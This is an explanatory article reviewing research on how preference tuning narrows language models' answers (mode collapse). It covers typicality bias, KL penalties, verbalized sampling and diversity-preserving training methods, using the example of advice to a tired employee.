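To test for this bonus, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, and calculated how probable each answer was under two base models. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates had a standard error of about 0.07, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

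In practical terms, an answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the better helpfulness rating. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness lowered the underlying estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

Equally correct answers aren't always equally useful, though. A typical answer may be clearer, better organized or closer to what the person asked, and raters would then have good reason to call it more helpful. The estimates of α therefore probably reflect some real differences in quality as well as bias.

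Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets with five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence about people because the comparison did not hold correctness constant and the ratings in one dataset came from GPT-4.

The effect on the tuned model follows from putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum. The typicality bonus contributes a factor of exp(α ln s / β), which equals s raised to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the starting probability s gives

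p* ∝ s^γ × exp(true usefulness/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally useful, only the first factor differs between them, so the tuned model raises each starting probability to the power γ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The table shows the result for the three recommendations if they start at 60%, 30% and 10%.

| α/β | γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
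| 1 | 2 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 88.5% | 11.1% | 0.4% |

For example, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 give an exponent of 3, which cuts advice to resign from one answer in ten to about one in 240. The calculation matches that for a sampling temperature of 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers and training builds it into the model. A user who then lowered the temperature would narrow the answers further.

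The HelpSteer estimate of α = 0.57 has to be converted before it goes into the formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. Without the conversion, β = 0.1 would give an even stronger effect, with γ at 6.7 and A's share at 99%. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. γ is then only 1.03 at β = 0.1, though it reaches 3.9 at β = 0.001. HelpSteer is good evidence that the bonus exists, but it doesn't establish that γ is large in practice.

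The bonus for typical text also applies to wording, not directly to recommendations. A reply that uses ordinary language to recommend resigning may be about as typical per token as one that recommends talking to the manager. Typicality bias would then make the replies sound alike without making the advice much more uniform.

More ratings of the same kind would not solve these problems, because they would only make the reward model a more precise summary of such ratings. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, a perfectly estimated reward can still contain typicality bias, and the effects of differences between raters also persist as the dataset grows.

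### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so developers can compute it between two models in two directions. The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's answers. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, which gives Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where sᵢ and pᵢ are the probabilities that the starting and tuned models give answer i. Forward KL becomes very large if the tuned model almost never gives an answer that the starting model gives often.

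A common rule of thumb is that fitting a model with forward KL spreads its probability over all the good answers, while reverse KL can leave it with only one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these behaviors "mode covering" and "mode seeking". If the rule holds, developers could protect rare answers by switching the penalty from reverse to forward KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the rule that reverse KL settles on one peak while forward KL stretches across both doesn't carry over to preference tuning. It holds for models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A flexible model can reproduce both peaks with either form of KL, so the result depends on whether the target itself has two peaks. The target often has only one when the KL penalty is weak or the starting model already favors one answer.

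The forward penalty has a different optimum. Maximizing Σ pᵢrᵢ + β Σ sᵢ ln pᵢ, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

pᵢ* = βsᵢ / (Λ − rᵢ),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their starting proportions. Applying both formulas to an even start and a 60% majority for A shows how much the direction changes.

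| β | A's share with reverse KL | A's share with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 98.8% |

At β = 0.1, B keeps a 10.8% share under forward KL but only 1.7% under reverse KL, a difference that could matter to the people who need B. As β falls, B's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially in 1/β under the reverse one. But lowering β by a factor of ten takes more from B's share than switching from reverse to forward KL can restore. GX-Chen and colleagues are therefore right that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction, though direction also matters.

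Other penalties have the same limit. Xiao and colleagues showed that the starting model's influence remains when KL is replaced with other members of a broad family of divergences. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, proved that KL and a symmetric alternative, Jensen-Shannon divergence, both allow nearly all the probability to concentrate on one strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. They also trained Qwen and Phi models on reasoning problems and saw accuracy drop suddenly late in training, with either penalty and with none. A program could check the answers to those problems, so a similar drop may not occur with advice.

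*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but its proof shows only that tuning never reduces an answer's probability to zero. The proof uses the same optimum, where exp(reward/β) is never zero. With β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started with the same probability, so no user will ever see the second answer.

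### How far real training follows the formula

The formulas describe a model that has fully optimized its objective. Real training usually stops earlier, and the change in variety can be small. GX-Chen and colleagues used two standard methods to train Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot conversations with a reward model. On a test set of open-ended prompts, the average number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, differences well within the margin of error. Variety in meaning fell by about 12%, from 0.220 to 0.193 and 0.192, while variety in word sequences rose.

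Xiao and colleagues also found a modest effect in two models, neither of which came close to always giving the same answer. When they tuned Llama-2-7B with standard RLHF, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduced the entropy of its answers from 1.05 to 0.92. With the smaller OPT-1.3B, the same change left entropy almost unchanged, at 1.84 before and 1.85 after.

In other experiments, training narrowed the answers more than the optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B the same reward for producing a 1 or a 2 in the right format and no reward for any other output. At the optimum, the model would have kept its starting ratio of 1s to 2s. Instead, in all but one of the runs with a standard penalty, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favored from the start.

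Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a likely explanation. During training, a model gets more practice on the answers it already gives often. In their simplified model without a penalty, the ratio of two answers changes over time according to

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. If two answers are equally good and better than average, the more common one has the larger product and pulls ahead.

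For example, suppose 30% of a model's replies give good advice to talk to the manager, 10% give equally good advice to resign, and 60% give poor advice. Good replies get a reward of 1 and poor replies get 0. Solving the equation shows that when poor replies have fallen to 1%, 95% of replies advise talking to the manager and 4% advise resigning. The ratio between the two has risen from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1, even though both always received the same reward.

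Sinha and colleagues' equation doesn't support their claim that such a collapse is inevitable even when all rewards are equal. If every answer earns the same reward, a is zero for all of them and the ratio doesn't change. It drifts only when some worse answers pull the average reward below what the others earn. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back toward its starting value, but a weak penalty may have little effect before training ends. The equation also assumes that the model can adjust each answer separately, whereas a real language model uses the same weights for all of them.

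It also matters whether an "answer" means a complete text or a recommendation. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from their starting models and found that one reply was often vastly more probable than the other, which is the condition for preference collapse. They suspect length is partly responsible, because each additional token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below 1. A long reply can therefore be far less probable than a short one that gives the same advice.

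The probability of recommending A is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that recommend it. If all those texts have the same reward, the formulas apply to recommendations unchanged. If the rewards differ, a small β favors the highest-scoring texts. One very well-written reply that recommends resigning could then outweigh thousands of ordinary ones that recommend talking to the manager. The model would still collapse, but not necessarily onto the most common advice.

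The loss of variety that Fortier and colleagues measured after DPO lies between these extremes. It is in the direction the theory predicts, but we can't tell from it whether majority preferences, pooled needs or typicality was the cause. To separate these causes in the example of the tired employees, researchers would need to know how often the model gave each recommendation before tuning, which recommendation each rater needed and how strongly, and how the ratings changed when only the wording became more familiar.

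## Are rare options still in the model, and can prompts bring them out?

Advice that a chatbot never seems to give may still be in the model, because preference tuning with a KL penalty can make an answer extremely unlikely but can't reduce its probability to zero. Advice to resign, for example, could be missing from a chatbot's replies in three ways.

- *Unlikely but possible to sample.* The model recommends resigning in, say, one answer out of a hundred.
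- *Available only on request.* Hundreds of answers to the plain question never mention resigning, but the model discusses it sensibly when a user asks for several options.
- *No longer recognized.* The model can't tell which of two replies puts health before income, so even a direct request for that point of view fails.

Someone who asks once and hears "talk to your manager" can't know which of these is true. Asking again helps only if a missing option is merely unlikely. Even then, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a user needs 29 answers if its probability is 10% per answer, 299 if it is 1% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

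### Rare rhymes in a million poems

The largest search for unlikely answers used poetry. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination. Sixteen open models then responded to all of these prompts, producing about 1.1 million poems.

The poems were very repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Yet each model also rhymed thousands of different words, from 3,794 for Qwen3 4B to 6,929 for OLMo 3.1 32B, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart.

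The models used most of these rhymes rarely. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all uses, compared with 12% in a collection of published poems by people. Part of that gap exists because each model wrote about 49 times as many poems as the collection contains, and common pairs tend to take a larger share of a larger sample.

Matthews and Hamilton call the models "lazy" because they can produce varied poems but seldom do. But not all the rare words were good. Qwen models wrote "unrelentless" in 20 poems, and some of the words that only one model family used were formatting errors. The researchers didn't assess the poems' quality.

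The study also doesn't show that repeating one question would reveal the rare rhymes, because the poems came from about 70,000 different prompts. A rhyme that is rare overall may be an ordinary choice in a sonnet about prison. Advice could work the same way. A model might suggest resigning when users describe savings and a doctor's warning, but almost never in reply to "My job is wearing me out."

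### Describing three options but giving one

A model can state the right proportions for a set of answers and still give the same answer every time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o how often to give each of several answers, then asked it for one answer at a time, 200 times. When the target was 50%, 30% and 20%, GPT-4o gave the first answer 98% of the time. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, it always answered A, and when the researchers swapped the two percentages, it switched to B.

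The error here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A chatbot that always recommends talking to the manager (A), when the target is 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, has an error of (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. Across five targets, eight prompts for a single answer had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. Some of these prompts named the bias or told the model to reason step by step. Two prompts for a whole set of answers at once, either as a list of examples or as probabilities, had an error of 0.03.

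That contrast exaggerates what the model can do, because the prompt stated the proportions and the model only had to repeat them in its description. A test with 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more informative, since GPT-4o had to estimate the proportions itself. Its direct estimates had an average error of 0.22. When it answered each question in the role of 100 different people, the combined answers had an error of 0.46. On the 25 questions where the direct estimates were worst, their error was 0.34, still lower than the 0.49 for the role-played answers.

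Post-training moved models' output proportions further from their targets. In the OLMo 2 family, the average error on stated targets was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Even the base model was not a reliable sampler. Preference tuning can't be the only cause, because the error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose published description says it had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF.

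### Why a higher temperature doesn't help much

A model's raw score for a possible next token is called a logit. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their logits. Jang and colleagues found gaps between the top two answers ranging from 3.75 to over 16. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the leading answer about 1.2 million times as likely as the runner-up.

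Turning that into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of 14/ln(7/3), or nearly 17, but the programming interface allows a maximum of 2. At that setting, the runner-up would still appear in fewer than one answer in a thousand. Even the smallest gap, 3.75, would require a temperature of about 4.4, and temperatures this high also make nonsensical tokens much more likely.

Other experiments also found that raising the temperature adds little variety. In *More Is Not More* (2026), which simulated public opinion, a high temperature had a negligible effect, while a one-sentence description of a role increased variety about 2.5 times as much as the best of four simple tricks. *MemBubble* (2026) examines chatbots that remember earlier conversations, and finds that raising the temperature above 1 added little variety and didn't make up for what memory had removed. Users of reasoning models may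 not be able to change the temperature. The commercial models in *Gacha Decoding* (2026), a comparison of methods for getting varied answers, don't allow it while their thinking mode is on.

Rewording or rearranging the prompt seems to work better than raising the temperature. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the survey question and the position of the role description, which reduced the error of the role-played answers from 0.46 to 0.36. On 20 of the questions, this variation raised entropy by 0.42, compared with 0.07 for a temperature of 1.5. Changes to spaces and punctuation had almost no effect.

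*Artificial Hivemind* found that paraphrasing prompts made little difference, but its similarity scores can miss a change in the recommendation. Even when rephrasing changes the advice, the user has no reason to think the new answer suits them better.

### When a model no longer recognizes a point of view

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training can do more than make an option unlikely. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. A made-up example is whether to accept a job abroad or stay near one's parents. For each of six values, they trained one copy of each model (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) to prefer one side and another copy to prefer the other. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, two subjects they had left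 out of training.

They tested each copy in three ways.

1. For the default, they asked the question without mentioning a point of view.
2. For steerability, they told the model to answer according to one side and then according to the other. A question counted only if the model followed both instructions.
3. For recognition, they described one side and asked which of the two actions expressed it, then did the same for the other side.

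With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before finishing one pass through the training examples. Steerability started high and declined more gradually. In both RLHF and DPO, it fell further with a weaker KL penalty. A model trained toward individualism would then recommend the individualist action even when told to put the family first.

The recognition test separates two explanations for this failure. Dierking and colleagues call the failure "won't" if the model identifies the family-first action but doesn't choose it, and "can't" if the model can't identify the action. Most were "can't" failures, and models that failed a recognition question rarely followed both instructions on the same question.

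A model that answers a recognition question incorrectly may still have the knowledge. Training rewarded the models for picking the same side in every multiple-choice question, and they may have kept doing so when the question was about something else. Some models that no longer chose the other side's action could still argue for that side in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training.

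The recovery experiment supports this more hopeful reading. Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama copies, whose recognition and steerability were both near zero, and trained them only to identify which action matched which side. After a few updates, both scores exceeded 90% on new questions, while the default stayed largely the same. Because the training was so short, it probably restored access to something the model had already learned. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may have come from practice with that wording.

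The training was also deliberately extreme, with every example favoring the same side. An ordinary chatbot's training mixes many aims, and the experiment doesn't show how often commercial models reach this point. If one did, users could not fix it with a prompt, because the repair changes the model's weights.

In ordinary chatbots, it is more plausible that a rare option appears only on request. For example, in Kumar and colleagues' experiment on advice, Olmo became almost three times as likely to challenge the user constructively when the prompt described that approach.

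### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several answers and their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues developed it in response to the typicality bias they had found in human ratings.

1. The prompt asks for five possible responses to the user's question, each with its text and a numeric probability.
2. It also tells the model to "sample at random from the full distribution". An alternative version asks for the tails of the distribution, with a probability below 0.10 for each response.
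3. The model writes all five in one reply, so each new response follows the earlier ones in the same text.
4. Software or the user then reads the whole set or picks one response from it. For 30 responses, the software repeats the request six times, or asks for five more in the same conversation.

A user could type a short version: "Give me five possible answers to my question, sampled at random from the full distribution, and state the probability of each."

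The method relies on a collapsed model having a different mode for each prompt. If the prompt requests one joke about coffee, the mode is the most typical joke. If it requests five, the mode is a typical list of five, which contains several jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that also requesting probabilities increases variety further, because the most likely reply is then a set that resembles the range of answers the model learned in pretraining. The model can therefore offer variety even if it always gives its most probable reply, because that reply contains several answers.

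In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as ordinary prompts.

| Task | One text per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes, but most of the improvement for poems and stories required asking for probabilities as well.

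Zhang and colleagues followed a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model through post-training. The base model's poems scored 45.4% for variety. With ordinary prompts for a single poem, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at around 30%, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's. DPO therefore roughly halved the variety that ordinary prompts produced but removed little of the variety that a different prompt could bring out.

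Larger models benefited more. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as their smaller versions, and lost less quality. A Claude model judged quality using a rubric for creative writing, which doesn't measure whether advice is sound.

### Whether the probabilities are necessary

Later tests suggest that asking for a list matters more than asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that told the model to list all possible answers. For questions with a known set of answers, such as countries in North America, they calculated what share of the set appeared in 50 answers. With GPT-4o, the share was 89.8% for the list prompt and 68.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

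Asking for probabilities accounted for little of that difference. A similar system prompt without that request covered 68.1%, almost the same as verbalized sampling. When the researchers added probabilities to their own list prompt, coverage fell from 89.8% to 84.3%, though with Llama 3.1 8B it rose slightly, from 88.6% to 89.8%. These scores are higher when correct answers differ from one another, whereas Zhang and colleagues' human raters compared the style and plot of creative texts, so both results could be right.

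Long lists had drawbacks in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Among 50 answers to open-ended questions from real users, the average number of distinct answers rose from 13.7 with separate requests to 27.8 with lists, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a reward model's scale. On another set of questions, the listed answers were about two thirds shorter. Later items in a list also tended to be worse. Advice needs room to explain whom an option suits, so three or four developed options should be more useful than 50 short ones.

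In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found a much smaller benefit with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. They asked it to draw outcomes from 100 mathematical distributions, such as the highest roll of several dice. Verbalized sampling reduced the typical error, adjusted for chance, only from 0.59 to 0.52. Even the best temperature for each distribution, chosen with knowledge of the right answer, reduced it only to 0.48. The method may be weakest with small models and unfamiliar distributions, which would fit the larger gains that Zhang and colleagues saw in larger models.

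A prompt also doesn't bring out everything a model learned in pretraining. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) combines verbalized sampling with a method that restores some of a tuned model's layers to their pretrained state. The combination worked better than either method alone, which suggests that the prompt alone had missed some correct answers.

### Asking for a less obvious answer

Asking a chatbot for less obvious advice usually replaces one standard answer with another. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of its answers. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52%. Collier's recommendations also converged on a shared second answer.

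For the tired employee, the second answer is probably a job search (B). If the chatbot gives everyone B instead of A, it serves 30 people instead of 60. If it gives B as well as A, people can choose between them, and up to 90 can find what they need. The ten who should resign (C) would have to ask for yet another option, and would need some reason to think one exists.

A user can get C directly by asking for a particular point of view, such as advice that puts health before income or the best case for resigning. But this only helps people who already suspect what they need, and the chatbot may argue for resigning just as readily to someone who shouldn't resign.

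### A list for the hundred employees

Suppose a chatbot recommends A in 98% of its answers, B in 1.9% and C in 0.1%. The table shows how many of the hundred people get suitable advice on average with different requests. The temperature figure treats each recommendation as a single choice, and the last three rows assume that the chatbot's list contains A, B and C.

| Request | People served |
|---|---|
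| One answer at temperature 1 | 59 |
| One answer at temperature 2 (A 85%, B 12%, C 3%) | 55 |
| A less obvious answer, always B | 30 |
| A list, from which software picks one option with equal chances | 33 |
| A list with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, from which software picks one option in those proportions | 46 |
| A list that the person reads, with the conditions under which each option suits | up to 100 |

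Every method that ends with one random recommendation serves fewer people than the collapsed chatbot does. Zhang and colleagues picked single responses from the set when simulating people deciding whether to donate to charity. That makes sense for a simulation, but not for advice to one person.

The prompt that asks for low-probability options could be even worse. If the model's stated probabilities were exactly 60%, 30% and 10%, asking for options below 10% would exclude all three, and the list would contain only suggestions that suit nobody in the example. Asking for options below 35% would keep B and C.

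A useful list gives the person a way to choose. For the tired employee, it might contain the following options.

- *Talk to your manager* if the workload is the main problem and you haven't yet asked for a specific change.
- *Look for another job while you stay in this one* if earlier talks changed nothing, or you dislike the work itself, and you can manage for a few more months.
- *Resign now* if the job is damaging your health and you could live on savings until you find another.

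The conditions matter most for resigning, because it is the hardest of the three options to undo. A list without conditions gives the 90 people who shouldn't resign no reason to rule it out. If 5% of them resigned, four or five people would leave a job they should have kept, while at most ten would benefit.

If a user asks for five options, the chatbot could still leave out C and list five ways to talk to the manager. The user can reduce that risk by asking for options that lead to different outcomes, including at least one that means leaving the job, although none of these studies tested such a prompt.

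Some people may welcome the disagreement in such a list. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, a single GPT-4 answer to a question, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted. Four participants had a question about work-life balance. Most of the separately sampled answers to it repeated the theme of setting boundaries. One participant noticed that the answers left out delegating tasks, and another noticed conflicting suggestions.

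Showing ten answers had no statistically significant effect on trust or perceived workload. In interviews, participants were more comfortable with disagreement in advice than in answers to factual questions. Four people are too few to establish this difference, and the question came from an imaginary senior engineer, so participants weren't choosing advice for themselves.

### What a stated probability means in advice

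If a chatbot writes "resign: 0.05", the number could be the share of texts that recommend resigning, the share of good advisers who would recommend it, the share of tired employees it suits or the chance that it suits this user. The verbalized sampling prompt doesn't specify which, and these numbers can differ enormously. For the woman with a year's savings whose doctor has told her to stop working, resigning may be uncommon in the training text but very likely to suit her.

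Zhang and colleagues compared stated probabilities only with the first of these. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for American states, its average probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. As *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes, the checks covered closed sets of answers such as states, countries and programming languages. Advice has no closed set of answers, and how often a recommendation appears in web text is a poor guide to whether someone should follow it.

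The probabilities a model states can be badly wrong even where a right answer exists. In Arabi and colleagues' experiment, the small Qwen model's stated probabilities had a typical error of 0.71, no better than its draws. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) reports that frequencies in repeated samples were more reliable than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1 mini, but somewhat less reliable for GPT-5.4 nano. Neither source is safe to trust without checking it on the particular model.

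A user could easily mistake "0.05" for a judgment that resigning is wrong for them. Since plain lists do about as well at bringing out different answers, a chatbot that gives advice has little reason to show the numbers. The user can check a condition such as "if you could live on savings for six months".

None of these experiments tested verbalized sampling on personal advice for people whose circumstances the researchers knew. A direct test would give the same people a single recommendation, a plain list, a list with conditions and a list with probabilities. Informed advisers would need to judge the options, and the researchers would also need to record what each person chose. A list could contain the right option for everyone and still do harm if the people who should talk to their manager chose to resign.

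## Which training methods keep minority options?

Several training methods make a model give uncommon answers more often without making its answers much worse. Developers can change the examples a model learns from, the pairs of answers it compares or the reward it maximizes, or they can set a target for how often each point of view should appear. Most of these methods would increase the share of replies that advise the tired employees to resign, but few would help the model work out which of them should.

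### Giving rare examples more weight

Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that models lose variety in supervised fine-tuning because they neglect patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning examples and forget some of what they learned in pretraining. Their tempered focal (TOFU) loss is a modified form of ordinary cross-entropy.

- *Temperature.* The loss compares the examples with a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, which raises each one to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, with τ below 1. The copy can match the examples while the model itself stays less certain, so training pushes other answers down less.
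- *Focal weight.* An example counts for more if the model gives its answer a low probability. If that probability is p, the weight is (1 − p)ᵐ − m p (1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ ln p. With m = 2, an answer at 60% gets a weight of 0.41 and an answer at 10% gets 1.22.

Suppose 60% of the fine-tuning examples recommend talking to the manager, 30% recommend a job search and 10% recommend resigning. A model that fitted ordinary cross-entropy perfectly would reproduce those proportions. With τ = 0.7 and m = 2, values chosen for illustration, a perfect fit to the TOFU loss would change them to 46%, 35% and 19%. The method therefore nearly doubles the share for resigning instead of just preserving it. It would do the same for a careless recommendation that was equally rare in the examples.

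On the short instructions, ordinary fine-tuning raised the overlap between a model's answers to 36–47 out of 100, while TOFU kept it at 16–24. A model judge rated TOFU's answers only 0.1 to 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale than those from ordinary fine-tuning. Another loss, λ-PR, produced the most varied answers, with an overlap of 3–5, but they also received the lowest quality ratings, between 2.0 and 2.6.

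On grade-school math problems, TOFU raised the chance that Qwen2.5-Math-7B found the right answer in at least one of several attempts from 81.7% to 88.0%, but it lowered the share of individual attempts that were right from 60.1% to 46.8%. This trade-off benefits people who can check many answers. People who ask for advice usually ask once and have no answer key, so the drop in single-attempt accuracy matters more to them.

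### Separating what to recommend from how to write it

Fine-tuning teaches a model to write good answers, but also to favor the kinds of content that are common in its training examples. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to keep the improvement in quality while preventing the shift in content.

1. Before pretraining, another model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, its setting or an action in it. The new model learns to write the tags and then the passage.
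2. In fine-tuning, the example answers have tags too, but the loss ignores the model's predictions of them. The model learns to write a good answer for given tags, while its choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining.
3. When a user asks something, the model first writes tags and then an answer that follows them.

The researchers measured variety in stories by the average entropy of eight features, including location and genre. Their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with their method, which closed about 85% of the gap between the first two scores. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 62.3% with the method and 62.4% without it.

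The method works poorly without tags in pretraining, so a developer can't simply add it to a finished base model. The experiments also provide little evidence about large commercial models.

For the tired employees, a tag could name the recommended action. C, the advice to resign, would then keep roughly the share it has in pretraining text that follows a similar complaint. That share could be 1% or 30%, and some of that text would be reckless. Fine-tuning would make the advice better written without correcting how often the model gives it. This is a disadvantage if good advisers supplied the fine-tuning examples, because the method would also preserve pretraining habits that their examples should change.

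### Learning from many answers at once

An ordinary fine-tuning example shows one answer to a prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models on a description of a task followed by many valid outputs in random order. The outputs might be poems of one type, draws from a probability distribution or one person's survey answers. The collection has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources.

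The loss is computed only on the outputs. The model has little more than the description to use when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the likely outputs in the right proportions. For later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier ones.

Across 22 tasks with checkable answers, Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B gave an average of 6.2 different valid answers per task in 100 samples. The version trained with Spectrum Tuning gave 40.5, but it also gave invalid answers more often. Models trained this way generally did worse on standard tests than ordinary assistants.

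Such a model would learn from good advisers' replies to the sentence about the tiring job to recommend A, B and C in the same proportions as the advisers. The training could also improve fit, because many of the texts contain several answers from the same person. In a test on the World Values Survey, Gemma used some of a person's answers to predict others. It was right 42.6% of the time after Spectrum Tuning, 42.1% as a base model and 40.4% as an ordinary assistant.

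That gain is small, but the model became much better at estimating its own uncertainty. The average gap between its probabilities and its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 22.3 for the ordinary assistant. A chatbot that can realistically estimate how likely an option is to suit someone has a better basis for deciding when to ask a question.

### Preferring good answers that are also rare

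Direct preference optimization learns from pairs of replies, and developers often pair the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DivPO, which chooses the pairs differently and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

Suppose a model writes seven replies to the tired employee and a reward model scores them. The scores and probabilities are invented.

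| Reply | Reward | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, with a plan for the conversation | 10 | 4% |
| A, in general terms | 9 | 6% |
| B, with a timetable | 8.5 | 2% |
| C, if the person has savings | 7.5 | 0.1% |
| A, "talk to someone" | 2 | 5% |
| C, "quit tomorrow" | 1 | 0.2% |
| B, one dismissive line | 0 | 1% |

1. The developer sets a threshold ρ as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores. With ρ = 30%, replies that score at least 7 are candidates to prefer, and replies that score at most 3 are candidates to reject.
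2. Among the good replies, the method picks the rarest, which is the advice to resign with savings.
3. Among the poor replies, it picks the most common, which is "talk to someone".
4. Training then makes the first of these more likely relative to the second.

Standard pairing would have preferred the planned conversation to the dismissive line, which would not encourage C. With ρ = 20%, the cutoff would be 8 and DivPO would prefer B, so whether C benefits can depend on a small change in the threshold. DivPO also doesn't directly discourage "quit tomorrow" here, because it rejects common bad replies before rare ones.

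DivPO can't select a reply that never appears in the pool. Song (2026) points out in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that preference training works only on sampled responses. If a model recommends resigning in 1% of its replies, a pool of 100 has about a 63% chance of including that advice, and the chance drops to about 10% if the model recommends it in 0.1% of replies.

Lanchantin and colleagues first had Llama 3.1 8B invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. On average, 24% of its values were distinct. That share fell to 9% with standard pairs chosen during training and rose to 54% with DivPO. Variety was easy in this task because any correctly formatted answer earned full marks.

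The tradeoff is clearer in a task that asked for five words to use in a story. With ρ = 30%, DivPO's words were 74.6% more varied than those from standard training, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. When the researchers turned such words into full stories, raising ρ to 50% increased variety further but lowered quality below that of the original Llama model.

A preference pair can also force a choice between equally good answers. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that record ties instead. Ties would suit a case where good advisers consider looking for another job and resigning equally sound. They wouldn't help when most raters prefer the advice to talk to the manager but a minority of people need something else.

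### Matching the raters' preferences

Ordinary preference tuning can turn a small majority into near unanimity because its result depends on the starting model and on a power of the raters' odds. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The model then maximizes

Σ pᵢrᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and the best probabilities are proportional to exp(rᵢ). These are the same proportions that the Bradley-Terry model uses to describe the raters. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, the tuned model gives it 51% of the time, whatever the starting model did. If raters favor the three recommendations in the proportions 60/30/10, C gets exactly 10%.

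When the formula applies to every possible text, it can make nonsense more likely than sensible advice. Suppose a million nonsensical replies each have a reward 10 points below that of the advice to resign. Each is very unlikely, but together they are about 45 times as likely as that advice (10⁶ × e⁻¹⁰). Xiao and colleagues therefore use a version restricted to replies that resemble natural language.

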